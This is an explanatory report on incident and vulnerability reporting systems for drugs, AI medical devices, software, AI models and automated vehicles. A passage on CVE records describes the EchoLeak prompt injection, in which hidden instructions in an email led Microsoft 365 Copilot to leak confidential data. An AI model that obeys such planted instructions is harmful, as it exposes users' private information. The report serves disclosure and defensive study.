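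The other three numbers in the table can also distort the result. If the manufacturer changes drug X so that it no longer causes nausea, and b falls from 180 to 80, the PRR doubles to 20 even though liver failure is as common as before. If a scandal about another drug raises c from 100 to 600, the PRR for drug X drops to 1.75, below the usual threshold, which can hide a real problem.

Above all, the PRR cannot measure risk, because it does not include the number of people who took the drug. Suppose the 20 reports covered every case. The rate would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people had taken drug X and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million had, but the PRR would be 10 in both cases. The PRR also cannot separate the effect of a drug from the effect of the illness it treats. If doctors prescribe drug X for hepatitis, many of its users already have damaged livers.

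A high PRR is therefore a reason to investigate. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency is legally required to screen its drug reports every two weeks and publish possible signals every quarter. It warns that a listing does not mean the drug causes the harm. If further study confirms the risk, the FDA may change the label or require special precautions. Such study usually requires records of everyone who received the product, including those who stayed well, which the Valencia researchers had for a whole region.

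These limits matter more now that anyone can search the reports as they come in. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace seven separate databases and publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save $120 million over five years. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* (2026) welcomes the data but criticises the lack of guidance for the public. The dashboard shows how many reports a drug has but not how many people take it, and it does not calculate measures such as the PRR.

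### AI-enabled medical devices

Software that reads scans or predicts illness can count as a medical device in the United States. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have much the same reporting duties for these devices as for older ones such as pacemakers. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or 5 days if the danger calls for urgent action. The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE.

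In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of MAUDE's reports on AI devices. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. All the devices had come through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths.

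Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in samples from patients, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others. The products may have more users, or their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting.

Many reports lacked basic facts. Babic and colleagues checked four fields, and reports on AI devices were less complete than reports on devices in general in all four.

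| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts of blank and "no information" entries come to 65%. Both figures are well above the figure for all devices. Location matters especially for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do poorly in another with different patients.

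The categories were often misleading too. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither family thought the device was responsible. One "injury" concerned a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear. The company later found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Several "malfunctions" of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

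*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), compares reports with recalls for 903 AI devices. They searched for reports in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Only 52 devices had any report in MAUDE. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 22 of those had no entry in either source. The search, by manufacturer and device name, may have missed some entries, but about half of the recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, such as a company's own checks. Problems with how people used a device were linked to a higher risk of recall, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few recalls.

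### Why gradual loss of accuracy escapes the form

A malfunction report describes a particular device failing at a particular time. An AI model can become less accurate without any such event. In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 50 pneumonia cases a month and uses software that detects 90% of them on chest X-rays, so it misses about 5. After the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the detection rate falls to 80%, and about 10 patients a month go home without a diagnosis instead of 5. No doctor sees a malfunction, because the manufacturer had disclosed from the start that the software misses some cases, and any one of the 10 could be one of those.

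Probabilities raise the same difficulty. If software gives an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out to be healthy, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated. Babic and colleagues point out that this only becomes apparent when someone compares many predictions with the eventual diagnoses. Such a comparison is also needed to find out that a model makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another.

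They distinguish two causes of gradual decline. In covariate shift, the patients change. A glucose monitor developed with obese younger men, for example, may be less accurate for thinner older men. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the illness changes, as it might when a hospital moves a triage tool from general admissions to intensive care. Neither counts as an adverse event under the current rules. Doctors may also stop looking at a tool they find useless, and nobody has to report that.

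Babic and colleagues would keep the database but add a quarterly update from the manufacturer on important changes to the training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Manufacturers would also test whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would reveal problems that individual reports cannot, but they rely on manufacturers noticing the changes, and Babic and colleagues accept that some will happen without the manufacturers' knowledge. In the pneumonia example, the hospital knows about the new X-ray machine and has the final diagnoses, but the manufacturer may have neither piece of information.

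Babic and colleagues also consider a label, similar to the nutrition label on food, that states which patients the developer used to train and test the model. A hospital in California could learn from the label that the developer had tested its software only on middle-aged white men in New York, but not that the software had since become less accurate.

The FDA's 2026 changes mainly concern how it handles and publishes reports. The March announcement of AEMS contains nothing specific to AI devices. MAUDE was due to move to AEMS by the end of May, but in October UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* (2026) still described the transition as under way.

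Publishing reports faster will not fix poor ones. Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues studied summary reports, in which a manufacturer combines many events, for medical devices of any kind. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) gives their results for 6,308 summaries covering 159,503 events between July 2019 and June 2025. Manufacturers sent 55% of the summaries after the 30-day deadline, and 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, so anyone who relied on that field would miss 11,902 events.

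### Adverse event reports for AI in general

Two groups that include several of the same Stanford researchers have proposed a similar system for AI outside medicine. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four popular ideas for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. They cautioned against heavy regulation before anyone knew whether it would reduce the harms it targeted. They discussed the fear that language models would help people make biological weapons, for example, and argued that it was then unclear how much the models added to what a person could find in a library. They recommended that policymakers first reduce the gap between what companies and governments know about emerging risks, and suggested adverse event reporting as one way to do so.

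Gailmard and colleagues developed the idea further after comparing 11 American reporting systems. They recommend starting with a short, clear list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger people, so that trivial reports do not overwhelm the agency. The main developers would have to report these events, while users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. A developer that reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent might be protected from penalties. Regulators would revise the list as they learned more.

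A short list makes the system easier to run but limits what analysts can do with the data. The PRR for drug X depends on 10,000 reports about other drugs, most of them about ordinary complaints such as nausea. A database of only a few dozen disasters would offer nothing to compare a new case with. Voluntary reports would therefore have to supply the comparison cases, but people are least likely to file those reports.

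Gailmard and colleagues would also use existing channels where they can. Reports of AI failures in medical devices, for instance, would go to the FDA. That would spare hospitals a second form, but findings by Babic and colleagues suggest the FDA's form needs changes first. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would also need usage data, such as how widely a model is deployed or how often people make a certain kind of request.

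A more basic objection is that a drug report links a known product, usually at a known dose, to a particular patient, and a report of AI harm may lack all three. Product identity is probably the easiest of these to supply. A developer can update a model without its users noticing, and another company can adapt it and weaken its safeguards, so reports that name only the chatbot may group several different systems together. Weber and colleagues had a similar problem and had to exclude a patient whose records gave the cause only as an "Ayurvedic medication". Vaccine reports can include a batch number. An AI report could include the model version, the company that deployed it and the instructions that company added, as long as the log contains them.

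Dose is harder because AI has no natural unit of exposure. Developers can count conversations or completed tasks, much as vehicle regulators use miles driven, but a long conversation with a distressed teenager and a request for a recipe are not equal doses. Analysts would have to compare agents that have similar permissions and do similar work, because coding agents will have more reports of deleted files than translation tools, which cannot delete anything. They would also have to allow for differences between users. People who turn to a companion chatbot may already be lonely or depressed, just as people who take a drug for hepatitis already have liver disease. Researchers have begun to apply methods from epidemiology to AI incident databases, as a later section discusses.

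Sometimes there is no identifiable patient either. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the case looks much like a drug reaction, and a doctor or relative could report it. But a tenant rejected by a screening program may not know that a program was involved. Even if she finds out, she cannot tell from her own case whether the program treats people like her unfairly. Someone would have to compare its decisions across thousands of applicants, and the landlord or the software company holds those records.

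## Public lists of software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for instance to read private files. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have their own number, so people who report one can identify it exactly. The public lists can include vulnerabilities that nobody has ever exploited.

Vulnerability numbers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The non-profit organisation MITRE launched it in 1999 with US government sponsorship, according to MeriTalk, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it. MITRE shares the work of assigning numbers, and by September 2025 CISA (2025) counted more than 460 organisations that could assign them, including many software vendors.

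### From discovery to public record

Most flaws reach the list through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet while the vendor repairs the product. An authorised organisation, often the vendor, assigns a CVE number and publishes a short description. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, then adds a severity score and a list of affected products and versions to the record.

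A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot went through these steps in 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, documents and chats. The firm Aim Security discovered the flaw, which it called EchoLeak. An outsider could hide instructions in an email, and if Copilot read the email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and leak confidential material without the recipient clicking on anything.

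Aim told Microsoft about the Copilot flaw in January 2025. The repair took about five months, and the public heard nothing until it was complete, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. The security company Field Effect reports that Microsoft made the changes on its own servers in May. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Three days later, CISA added an assessment to the record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces. CISA knew of no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

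Field Effect rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives 7.5. The lower score reflects an assumption that an attacker could read data but not alter it or shut down the service.

The delay before publication protects users, because attackers read the records too. In 2026 the security company VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use for refrigeration. The company's decoy systems picked up the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March, so owners could only shield the device from the internet or replace it. But while Microsoft was repairing Copilot, secrecy prevented its customers from deciding for themselves whether to switch it off.

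### What a shared number makes possible

Aim called the Copilot flaw EchoLeak, while Microsoft called it "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The shared CVE number shows that both names refer to the same flaw. Organisations can also use CVE records to check whether they are exposed. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of its 2,000 programs and their versions. If a new record lists versions 4.0 to 4.3 of one program as affected, the hospital's software can find the 12 computers running version 4.2 and later confirm that staff have updated them. If CISA adds the number to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the hospital knows that attackers are already using the flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the European Union's vulnerability database also uses CVE numbers.

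Buyers can also look up a product's past flaws, but a long list may only mean that the vendor searched hard. Google fixed 433 flaws in a Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Google itself had reported 401 of the 433.

The EchoLeak record is less useful for checking exposure. It carries the tag "exclusively hosted service", and the field for the affected version contains only a dash. Every customer used Microsoft's servers, which Microsoft had already fixed. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains that customers did not need to do anything and that Microsoft published the notice only for transparency. Customers could learn that their data had been at risk, but not when the risk began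 or which version of Copilot they had been using.

### More records than analysts can process

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE records in 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, had predicted only about 66,000 for the full year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

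VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search code for flaws. Mozilla's engineers, for example, used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single Firefox release. Some of the growth comes from organisations adding older flaws to the list. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share is stable. If so, doubling the total would also double the number of exploited flaws, from 670 to roughly 1,400. But the US government's catalogue showed no increase by July, so it is unclear how much the number of flaws used in real attacks has grown.

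The NVD had fallen behind well before this surge. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) summarises a report by a US government inspector general, which found that NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse in February 2024, although it had known for two years that it would need a new one. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 records were waiting. The inspector general also found wasted effort. NIST calculated its own severity scores even though nearly 80% of submissions already had one, and CISA used the same contractor for an overlapping programme that often repeated work on the same flaws.

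NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that pace, a full year's work would cover about 42% of the records published by mid-November 2026. In April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" without enriching those records.

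The list of critical software in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) has no category for AI products. A flaw in an AI assistant used only by private companies could therefore go unanalyzed indefinitely unless someone exploits it or persuades NIST to look at it.

Even basic details can be wrong. MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication timestamps, and it plans to retire the system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026). Until then, anyone who uses those timestamps to calculate how quickly attackers exploit a newly published flaw may get the wrong answer.

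AI also makes it easy to report flaws that do not exist. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. In January 2026 he closed the project's bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. A stranger can produce a plausible report in a minute, but the maintainer may need an hour to check it. At that rate, if 95 of 100 reports are worthless, the team spends 100 hours confirming five real flaws. Mozilla had a better experience because its own engineers ran the search and had a strong incentive to discard false findings early.

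The CVE programme also depends on a single funder. In April 2025 CISA extended MITRE's government contract just before it expired. The extension was for 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. The near-lapse led to efforts to set up an independent CVE Foundation. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes the reforms CISA proposed in 2026 to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and records. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that other countries should help pay for a system they all use. A shared register of AI flaws would be just as vulnerable if one agency paid for it.

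### Compulsory reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

A CVE record makes a flaw public, but the CVE programme does not require vendors to tell the authorities when an attack is under way. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report to the authorities vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that the duty covers products already on the market, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027.

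| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

If a manufacturer learns of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of the manufacturer having a fix or a way to reduce the danger. If a fix is ready after 20 days, the report is due by day 34. If the manufacturer never finds either, the 14-day period never starts. The AI Act has different deadlines, which a later section covers.

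Manufacturers file reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which passes it to teams in other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional circumstances, ENISA at first receives only part of the information. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act does not require it to publish the report. Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak as an exploited vulnerability, since it knew of no exploitation.

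The early evidence is mostly about the platform itself. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version was in English only and that manufacturers had to type each notification into a web form. A manufacturer that chose the wrong national team might have to file again. ENISA planned to accept voluntary reports, including near misses, later. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* mentions an upgrade on 4 November but gives no count of notifications, so it is too early to judge whether manufacturers are meeting the deadlines.

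### Why a model's faults fit badly

Experts disagree about whether AI needs a separate scheme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that vendors may see no need for new policies if they can treat AI vulnerabilities as ordinary security failures. EchoLeak supports that view to some extent. It exposed confidential data in a named product, and Microsoft classified it as a form of injection, a familiar type of flaw in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for a command. But the 2025 paper examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. The policies covered faults in the models themselves less consistently.

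Many of those faults have nothing to do with a break-in. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may be working as its code specifies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the broader term "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

Flaws in language models can be hard to reproduce, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a prompt makes a model reveal private data in 3% of attempts. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54), while an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing a repair is even harder, because the developer would need about 1,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below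 0.3%.

A flaw in an AI system may also have no complete repair. A programmer can often correct the faulty line in an ordinary program, but retraining a model or adding a filter may only make the bad answer less frequent. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but The Decoder reports that experts saw it as a sign of a deeper problem with how AI agents separate trusted from untrusted data. Aim described it as one example of a class of flaws. A CVE record can mark a particular attack as fixed while similar attacks still work.

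A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat its competitors', but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another. Whoever finds such a flaw has to contact each company separately, and a company that nobody contacts may remain exposed.

Unannounced updates complicate vulnerability lists for AI, as they would side-effect reports, and even a version number may not identify the system. Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version and access route to repair a flaw. Most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

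### Standard reports and protection for researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, had proposed a response. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says the paper called for better reporting, infrastructure to coordinate responses, and protection for researchers who investigate flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such coordination could work. A central body would label each report with the models and kinds of harm involved, and companies and agencies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled with its Llama 3.3 model, even if the report was first sent to someone else.

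FLARE-AI turns the idea into a usable reporting form. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several public databases of AI incidents (covered in a later section). The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let reporters stay anonymous. They also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

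The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Submitting such material as evidence could be a crime, so the form directs reporters in these cases to specialised authorities. Everyone else answers questions suited to their case and can send the finished report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. The software produces the report in a standard machine-readable format and by default keeps no copy.

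A public list helps with flaws that affect several companies and makes it easier to identify the system involved. It does not make a model's behaviour predictable or provide a fix where none exists. A report could at least include how often the flaw appeared in a given number of attempts, so that the developer knows how many tests to run.

Researchers also need protection because testing a model's safeguards often means trying to make it misbehave, which may violate the company's terms of use. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, now offers its customers standard safe harbour terms for AI, according to MSSP Alert. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so it would not stop a claim by a third party whose data the researcher had exposed.

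Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had already found. The team then corrected confusing terms and added missing answer options. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form could also spread the problem that overwhelmed curl's maintainers, because someone could send the same worthless report to dozens of organisations with one submission.

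## Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes most of each report. NHTSA imposed this requirement in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued under its power to demand information about possible defects. Unlike NASA's aviation system and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the order makes reports both mandatory and largely public.

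NHTSA previously had little timely information about such crashes. Carmakers filed quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but only where someone had alleged a defect, and the forms did not show whether the car had automated features. Companies that only operated driverless vehicles did not have to file these reports, the agency told the trade publication FreightWaves for its article *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*.

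### Which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of system, which it defines using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as those used in driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

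The order currently names 106 companies, including carmakers, software suppliers and fleet operators. Drivers and independent dealers do not have to report. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable, regardless of fault, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Switching off Autopilot five seconds before hitting a parked lorry therefore does not exempt the crash. A vehicle can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it allegedly brakes without reason and two cars behind it collide.

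The deadline depends on the consequences and the kind of system.

| Most serious consequence | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
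| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle's data, a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit, and the company cannot wait to verify the claim before reporting. If it later learns that certain facts were materially different, such as whether the system was on, it must update the report the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

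### Fewer reports since 2025

Before June 2025, the order required companies to report a crash within one day if somebody died or went to hospital, or if the crash involved a vulnerable road user, and to send an update within ten days. Companies also had to report every other crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly statement even when they had nothing to report.

NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own investigators often did not follow up for several days. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow-away, and let one company report on behalf of others involved in the same crash. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the changes helped cut the estimated annual workload from 31,319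 hours to 19,208.

The agency considered further changes in 2026, when it sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension but asked for amendments. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency made none. It refused to exempt Level 2 systems because their reports had contributed to numerous investigations, and refused to add near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. The current version of the order is due to expire in April 2028, and the agency now plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

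### What the published reports can answer

NHTSA publishes the reports in files that anyone can download and updates them monthly. A reader can look up the make and model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and the company's own account of events. A reader can also search for a particular kind of crash, for instance one in which a driverless taxi hit a cyclist while turning. The agency uses the reports to decide where to inspect a vehicle, demand more information or open a defect investigation.

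Comparing companies is much harder, mainly because they learn of crashes in different ways. Some manufacturers receive data from the vehicle almost immediately after an impact, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable Level 2 crashes in a year. The first learns of 900 from data sent by its cars, and the second learns of 100 from its customers. If both report everything they know, the first appears to have nine times as many crashes. The second has broken no rule, because it does not know about the other 900.

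Reuters calculated in December 2024 that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported to NHTSA up to mid-October of that year. That share could reflect dangerous software, the large number of Teslas on the road, how much their owners use Autopilot, or how much crash data the cars send to Tesla. The reports alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where the agency publishes the files, describes several other problems with them. Two companies may report the same crash with different details, and one company may submit several versions of its report. NHTSA adds a common identifier so that users can group these reports, but the identifier may be missing or wrong if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes entered Level 2 systems as automated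 driving systems, or the reverse.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds a field while it considers a properly filed request. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether crashes became more common after a software update. Without the narrative, they may know that a vehicle hit a pedestrian but not what it did before or afterwards. The published dates also omit the day, so outsiders can notice a report that arrived six months late but cannot check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

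### Crashes per mile

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and crash rates can't be calculated without that figure. For example, if a hypothetical Firm A has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and Firm B has 20 crashes in 5 million miles, Firm A has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate.

Firm A: 100 / 50 million = 2 crashes per million miles

Firm B: 20 / 5 million = 4 crashes per million miles

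Firm B has one-fifth as many crashes but twice the crash rate, so a ranking based on the published reports would put the two firms in the wrong order.

Total mileage can mislead too, because some miles are harder than others. The next table divides the same crashes by type of road.

| | Firm A miles | Firm A crashes | Firm B miles | Firm B crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 10 million | 60 | 3 million | 18 |
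| Highways | 40 million | 40 | 2 million | 2 |
| Total | 50 million | 100 | 5 million | 20 |

Both firms have 6 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 per million on highways. Firm B's overall rate is higher only because it does a larger share of its driving in cities. That rate is also uncertain because it is based on few crashes. If crashes occur independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.2 per million miles.

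The reports are also hard to compare with crash records for human drivers, because the order requires operators of driverless vehicles to report many minor collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves without telling the police. Dividing each crash total by mileage would not correct for this, so researchers have to restrict the comparison to crashes that both sources record reliably, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

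NHTSA says the order is an early-warning mechanism and was not designed to rank companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular manufacturer. This approach makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, since a single report of a car ignoring a stationary fire engine may justify an inspection. But it does not help a passenger choosing between two taxi services or a city deciding whether to admit one. Requiring mileage from every company would also burden some more than others. The operator of a driverless fleet almost certainly knows how far its vehicles have travelled, and Waymo already publishes its mileage. A carmaker whose privately owned vehicles send back little data may not know how many miles their drivers covered with Level 2 assistance switched on.

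### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began moving the vehicle out of traffic. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet, at around 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

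Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but did not mention that the taxi had moved again and dragged the pedestrian, although the company knew this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to let officials see it for themselves on video, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them.

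California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that had started the manoeuvre.

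In September 2024 Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA that included a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports and a plan for improving them. The consent order also required information that the general order does not, including the number of vehicles Cruise operated and their mileage. In November 2024 the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

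The two payments totaled $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The California regulator could stop the service because companies needed its permission to operate. NHTSA's order lets the agency collect reports and penalize companies for bad ones, but it gives the agency no permit to withdraw.

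The omission was hard to detect from the form because a reader told that a taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped has no reason to suspect that it moved off again. The company's video showed the second movement, which was the most important fact. Some commenters in 2026 asked for independent verification of reports. NHTSA declined because checking each one would delay the early warning and add to the burden. It said it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates further where appropriate.

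Verification does not have to delay the first report. The company could still file within five days and preserve the video and sensor data, and NHTSA could later inspect a random sample. If a company omitted a decisive fact from 5% of its reports, inspectors who checked 60 randomly chosen reports would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

### Late reports from Tesla

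In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had often reported crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the crashes were supposed to be reported within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of them. Tesla had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

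The explanation matters because the deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. Suppose a Tesla crashed on 1 March, but a fault stopped the data from reaching the company's reporting staff, who found the case on 1 September. A report on 4 September would be on time if Tesla first had notice on 1 September, but almost six months late if the data had been on its servers since March. At the maximum daily penalty, a report 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million.

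NHTSA's questions to Tesla concentrate on what the company knew about crashes and when. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, lists more than 120 reports and asks for the date Tesla first received notice of each crash. Tesla had given its source for some of the crashes as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA wanted to know what employees had done to find them. The letter also asks about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars and the software that searches Tesla's data for reportable crashes.

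Some crashes may also be missing from the register. NHTSA had received allegations that customers told Tesla about crashes involving Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving system and that Tesla did not report them. The agency asked Tesla for a list of any such cases since August 2021.

Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to reply. NHTSA wrote to the company again under the same reference on 10 October. These documents set out the agency's suspicions and questions but contain no finding that Tesla broke the order. It is unclear whether the inquiry has ended.

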